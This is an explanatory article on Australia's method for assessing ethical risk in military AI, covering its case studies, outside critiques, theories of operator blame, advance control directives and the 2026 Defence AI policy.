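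The commander has little experience with AI and assumes the system is reliable. The operator releases tear gas instead of using lethal force. The occupants turn out to be fighters and cause casualties among friendly troops as they flee.

The system had not reported how confident it was. A confidence score would have helped, but the commander also needed to know that the system had inferred from objects that children were present and had not detected any people. Better training might have prompted the commander to ask. Even so, holding back lethal force could have been the right decision on the evidence available, and an inquiry would have to judge that decision separately from its bad outcome.

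The scenario also raises a legal problem that its discussion questions omit. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of tear gas as a method of warfare, so the supposedly cautious option may have been unlawful. A team can work through the Method's topics and still miss something important if none of its members has the relevant knowledge.

### What the case study recommended

Gaetjens and colleagues wanted Defence to decide who is responsible for an action that an AI system takes on its own, and how much a person must understand about a recommendation before it is fair to hold them responsible for approving it. The limited menu of plays makes responsibility harder to assign, because an operator might see a better plan but be unable to select it. It is unclear how much blame they should bear if the mission then fails.

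They recommended that operators and commanders learn how to operate such systems and also how the systems reach their recommendations. They said designers should learn when their military colleagues will be held responsible for a machine's decisions, so that they can build systems that make it fair to hold those colleagues responsible.

Their third recommendation was a policy on how Defence collects, processes, stores and uses data for AI. In another scenario, an operator has nystagmus, which makes the eyes move involuntarily. The eye tracker classifies these movements as inattention, and the operator later loses a promotion because of the results. The system recorded the movements correctly but misclassified them, so accurate records would not have prevented the injustice.

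The executive summary calls these "critical policy gaps", but the authors acknowledge that Defence may already have had relevant policies. They did not have the resources to check thoroughly. Their findings are therefore better evidence of what such policies should cover than of what Defence lacked.

They also advised developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the one that best helps a person decide. Gaetjens later told DSTG that "the most technically advanced solution might not actually be the best solution".

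They found the Method comprehensive and flexible, but asked for definitions of basic terms such as "ethical risk" and noted that it uses "governance" and "accountability" in unusual ways. They also wanted a guidebook with worked examples for each tool, and three or four questions for each topic to connect it to the checklist. They listed possible new topics, including data, contestability and interfaces.

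Another proposal was to rate each topic from 1 to 3 for each system, so that a team short of time could start with the worst risks. A 3 would mean a significant risk that the team must address before deployment. Defence could have used this rating as the missing threshold for a LEAPP, although Gaetjens and colleagues did not suggest this. In 2023, TAS also published the Responsible AI in Defence (RAID) Toolkit, according to the current version of *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility for civilian harm.

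### How far the two cases test the Method

Devitt co-authored both case studies, and Scholz co-authored the one on Athena. The studies are good evidence that people can use parts of the Method on a realistic project. A small company maintained a risk matrix through several milestones, and one analyst produced a long list of specific problems in about three months. Gaetjens and colleagues criticised the Method in detail despite Devitt's involvement.

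Gaetjens could ask Devitt what the Method meant, which most project managers could not do. Neither study compared the Method with an ordinary engineering risk process, so they don't show how many of the problems a competent team would have found without it. Having two separate teams apply it to the same system and compare their lists would at least show how much the results depend on the people involved.

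Athena was also an unusually favourable test case. Its selling point was that it would help soldiers avoid unlawful attacks, so its developer had a commercial reason to take ethics seriously. A missile maker that regards ethical paperwork as a burden would be a harder test.

Researchers outside the Athena project have examined whether this kind of software changes decisions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to operate a simulated remote weapon. Each trainee watched 12 short videos of an unknown person near friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels designed to resemble Athena's, and some of those labels were wrong. The rules allowed the trainees to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent, so they should have shot a person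 aiming a rifle but not one holding a camera.

Neither correct nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to the trainees' choices. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that soldiers will simply obey the machine. But it is a problem for Athena, because a developer could follow every step of the Method and still produce a warning that soldiers ignore.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust what they see. The labels might matter more if smoke hid half of a red cross, or if a wounded fighter lay among others who were still armed.

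## Reception, Devitt's later arguments and the 2026 Defence policy

The technology site iTnews covered the Method in the week of its release. Its article, *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI*, said that military AI projects "could soon be subject to" an ethical checklist and noted that the report was not official policy. Nine months later, in November 2021, Devitt and Copeland drafted a book chapter, *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (2022), in which they acknowledged that Defence still had no ethics framework for AI.

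### Outside assessments

Zoe Stanley-Lockman wrote the main outside assessment of the Method in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, written in August 2021 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. She compared the American defence principles with the views of US allies. France and Australia were the main allies that had published enough for a proper comparison. She called the Method "the clearest articulation of ethical AI for defense among the Indo-Pacific allies".

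Stanley-Lockman thought the LEAPP was one of the most concrete practices that any American ally had developed. It would let Defence check whether a contractor had dealt with the identified risks. The contractor would have a commercial reason to cooperate, because a legal problem discovered late could delay the project or prevent the sale. British defence scientists had published an introductory guide to AI safety and ethics, but it was voluntary. A Canadian framework helped officials spot ethical problems but gave them little advice on managing the risks.

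France's defence ministry intended to decide during design how critical each AI function was, and to require more safety, security and explainability from the critical ones. The LEAPP has no such scale, so the French approach was arguably better on this point.

Stanley-Lockman was also assessing a plan that Defence was still reviewing and trialling. She found little guidance on contestability, which under the civilian principles applies when an AI system "significantly impacts" people. She considered that threshold vague but thought the high stakes of military work might make serious harm easier to recognise. She added that the United States would need to know whether its joint projects with Australia could face formal challenges.

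Devitt and her co-author Damian Copeland, a colleague at TAS and the University of Queensland, quoted this assessment at length in their chapter for a book that Stanley-Lockman co-edited. They also cited favourable comments from a post that Copeland had co-written for the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog. As evidence of use, they listed Athena AI, the command-and-control case study and a trial within a research partnership of Australia and its closest intelligence allies. Most of the detailed discussion of the Method comes from its authors and their colleagues. Their praise may be deserved, but it is weak evidence of what an unconnected engineer or officer would think.

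The chapter is more useful for showing where the Method fits within Australian defence policy. In 2019 Australia described a nine-stage "system of control" for weapons, running from the legal framework through design, testing and training to evaluation after use. ADF doctrine required leaders to act ethically and lawfully. In its 2021 data strategy, Defence promised guidelines on the ethical use of data, but Devitt and Copeland point out that the research codes underlying those guidelines contain no guidance on developing AI for defence. The Method gave designers some of that guidance.

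Devitt and Copeland conclude that existing international law can govern AI-driven weapons as effectively as it governs other weapons. They also note that in 2015 a Senate committee doubted that the law of war and existing arms control agreements were enough, and wanted Australia to support international regulation of autonomous weapons. A project team cannot settle that dispute with the Method, because the team starts work after somebody has already decided to build the system.

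Sian Troath of the Australian National University made a broader version of this criticism in *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024). After reading American, British and Australian defence documents, including the Method, she argued that the language of trust and ethics helps armed forces adopt AI while drawing attention away from whom they will use it against and why. The documents require trustworthy AI to be ethical and ethical AI to be trustworthy, which keeps the discussion on the machine's design. She also quoted an interview in which Devitt said she wanted Australia to be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie". Troath thought this showed how defence experts portray their own side as virtuous.

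The criticism fits the Method's tools fairly well. A team could fill in every column of the risk matrix for a surveillance system without asking whether Australia should be conducting the surveillance. One possible answer is that governments decide whether to go to war, while soldiers are responsible for how they fight. Devitt relies on this traditional division in her later work. The argument is less convincing for a company, which can choose what to build and whom to sell it to.

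Troath concentrated on documents that used the language of trust prominently, so her sample cannot show how common that language is across defence writing. She acknowledged that she had not traced its effect on military practice or policy.

### When an operator is to blame

Gaetjens and colleagues had asked when it is fair to hold an operator responsible, and Devitt takes up the question in *Bad, mad, and cooked*. Drawing on the political scientist Neta Crawford, she writes that armed forces tend to blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, who are competent and well-meaning but whose organisation has put them in a position where they cannot decide properly.

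On her account, operators are morally to blame for harm only if their actions were a significant cause of it and were at fault, whether through intention, recklessness or negligence. They must also have:

- known enough about the situation
- been able to intervene
- been free to make their own decision.

An operator who acts on bad information is therefore not to blame, unless the operator did something that prevented them from being better informed.

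Devitt tests the idea on a civilian case. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive and, a year earlier, cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The driver was on her phone. She was blamed for the death, and Uber was not held criminally liable.

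Devitt considers the driver "cooked", because decades of research show that people stop paying attention when they monitor a system that rarely fails. But she accepts that the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road. The driver had kept herself uninformed, so she may well have been negligent under Devitt's own conditions.

The conditions help establish whether one person was at fault, but not how to divide the blame between that person and a company that made the mistake more likely. Devitt assumes that organisations can bear moral responsibility, and acknowledges that some philosophers reject this because an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame.

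Devitt's military example is the 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, which the Method had also discussed. The US military punished 12 of the 16 people involved. She objects that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems that had led to the attack. The 12 included a general, so the punishment reached higher than her description of a "moral crumple zone" might suggest.

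To find such problems before anyone is hurt, Devitt proposes adding questions to the critical decision method, an established interview technique. Researchers would ask operators when they felt responsible, when they felt free to use their own judgement and when they felt capable of deciding. The answers might show that a targeting display leaves people feeling unable to disagree with it. Devitt would combine the interviews with existing tests of what operators know about their situation, which would make the results more reliable. Researchers would still need to check what an operator could actually have done, because a drone operator could feel fully responsible for a strike he had no real chance of stopping.

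Devitt also worries about soldiers who feel more responsible than they should. She suggests that AI could limit how many disturbing images each operator sees, or spread them across a team. This might protect people from trauma, but an operator who sees less of a target may know less about it. That would weaken one of the conditions for holding the operator responsible.

### Orders written in advance

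Some autonomous systems act too fast for a person to intervene, and others do so little for so long that nobody can stay alert while monitoring them. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that commanders could make the important decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive". Devitt based the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

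If a navy wanted to send a smart torpedo to disable a ship, the commander would first work through possible engagements in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators. They could slow down a fast engagement or speed up a long patrol until the commander could judge each decision.

The directive would then describe the system, the missions it could perform, its legal limits, and the commander's goals and risk tolerance. It would also state who was responsible for each function and what records the system had to keep. Commanders would also have to consider inaction. For example, Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help Australians stranded at sea.

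Devitt argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have an advance directive, not that such weapons are acceptable in general. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force to people, and wants humans to be able to intervene in time and deactivate the others. An advance directive would not meet the demand for human intervention, because its purpose is to authorise actions when nobody can intervene. Devitt notes that Australia has not committed to the idea of advance directives.

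Devitt raises a serious objection herself. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but there is much evidence that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, patients and doctors struggle to foresee the choices they will face, and war is at least as unpredictable. She replies that engineers can limit a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from its authorised actions.

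The reply is strongest where it acknowledges limits. A directive for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles might cover nearly every situation that matters. Obedience is less reassuring in the torpedo's case, because the torpedo could hit a ferry that crosses its path by following a directive that does not mention ferries. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

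The medical comparison also fails on consent. Patients accept risks to their own bodies, while commanders would mostly accept risks on behalf of other people, including civilians who had no say in the directive. Devitt points out that commanders could face legal consequences and lasting psychological harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to take care, but they do not resolve the lack of civilian consent.

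### The 2026 policy

In March 2026, the Australian Department of Defence issued an AI policy that sets requirements, whereas the Method had offered suggestions. The policy applies to the ADF, the department and the Australian Submarine Agency, and covers AI for combat and office work, from research to decommissioning. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, follows its own ethical framework.

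Defence has to meet three requirements. Its use of AI must be lawful, it must follow five principles, and its controls must be proportionate to the risk. Under the five principles:

- Personnel must exercise informed judgement, and an identifiable official must answer for every outcome.
- Designers must make it possible to detect and correct unintended bias and harm that they could reasonably anticipate.
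- People must be able to trace the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs.
- Personnel must consider how each system could affect people.
- Systems must work reliably in well-defined uses, withstand interference and have provisions for failure.

A system's Accountable Officer is the official who answers for it at the current stage of its life cycle. Suppose Defence is acquiring software that finds vehicles in drone footage. The official in charge of the design might be the Accountable Officer during development, and a capability manager might take over when the software enters service. Before the handover, the first officer would have to document and accept the software's risks and limits and explain them to the second. Accountable Officers can delegate tasks but remain accountable, and everyone else answers for their own contribution.

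Unlike the Ethical AI Risk Matrix, this arrangement identifies who accepted the remaining risk. It also partly closes the accountability gap that Gaetjens and colleagues found in their command-and-control case.

Under Devitt's conditions for blame, the arrangement could still be unfair. An Accountable Officer might inherit a system they barely understand and have little power to change. They would have to answer for its failures but might not deserve the blame, and the policy contains no guidance on how an inquiry should separate accountability from blame. A careless inquiry could blame the officer anyway, creating another moral crumple zone at a higher rank.

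### How the policy compares with the Method

The five facets all have a rough equivalent in the policy, though the Method goes into more detail on many topics.

| Facet | Closest part of the policy | What the policy requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Accountable Officers | A named official at each stage and documented handovers | How much the official must understand |
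| Governance | Proportionate controls; effects on people | A suitable "control model" for each system | How systems should report their confidence |
| Trust | Reliability and security; bias and harm | Monitoring and reporting of bias and harm | Supply chains, sovereign capability and privacy |
| Law | Lawfulness | Legal advice on AI weapons at the earliest opportunity | Protected symbols, surrender and de-escalation |
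| Traceability | Explainability | Traceable inputs and outputs | Which data, tests and decisions to record |

A control model describes how people and an AI system work together. For example, a person might approve each action or supervise a system that acts by itself. The policy lets the Accountable Officer choose the model and does not require a human to make any particular decision.

Some omissions matter less than they appear to. IHL still protects the red cross, for example, although a designer who reads only the policy won't be reminded to consider how the software should recognise one. The policy also lacks a process for contesting an AI system's output.

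The overlap does not prove that the Method influenced the policy. The Australian Department of Defence attributes the five principles to two civilian sources, the 2019 AI ethics framework and a 2024 policy for the whole government. It also presents the policy as a way to carry out three international commitments on military AI. The policy does not mention the Method or any of its tools, even in its list of related documents. Devitt and colleagues had also studied the 2019 framework, so the resemblance may come from a common source. It is unclear whether Defence ever formally adopted the checklist, the matrix or the LEAPP.

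### Criticism and the case for a short policy

The policy is only 11 pages long and gives little detail on implementation. It has no forms, worked examples or risk scale. It requires controls to be proportionate but doesn't specify how an Accountable Officer should judge what is enough, for example when deciding whether a targeting tool needs independent testing.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the policy general, because it has to cover both a warehouse robot and an autonomous submarine, and Defence expects to update it as the technology changes. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance. Parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and, for the intelligence agencies, an Inspector-General provide external oversight. A general policy depends on Defence producing the detailed guidance project teams will need. In April 2026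 the Department of Defence listed the policy as the only resource on its AI governance page, although the policy was then only about a month old.

*The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* was published in The Strategist in June 2026. Its author did not discuss the March policy, but argued that governance had not kept up with planned military investment of about A$425 billion over the following decade. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, AI could produce alerts faster than diplomats could respond. The author proposed points at which a system must wait for human review, audits of important decisions made with AI, and a public statement of which decisions Australia will never automate.

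The policy partly provides for the audits, since it calls for reviews after incidents and records of who accepted which risks. It does not mandate pauses or list forbidden uses. The article wrongly treats Article 36, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, as the source of a duty to use human judgement in targeting. The practical concern remains that an officer with seconds to respond may approve whatever the system recommends.

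Defence has continued to emphasise accountability. Veñegas (2026) reports in *From hardware to algorithms* that Defence's chief data officer and AI strategist discussed in August how commanders could remain accountable as autonomy changed the way they made decisions. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic question whether human operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices" on a battlefield full of sensors and data.

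They also ask how countries should divide responsibility for technology they develop together, for instance under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. An Accountable Officer must be an Australian Defence official. If an American company built the system, the people who best understood its faults might be outside that officer's authority.
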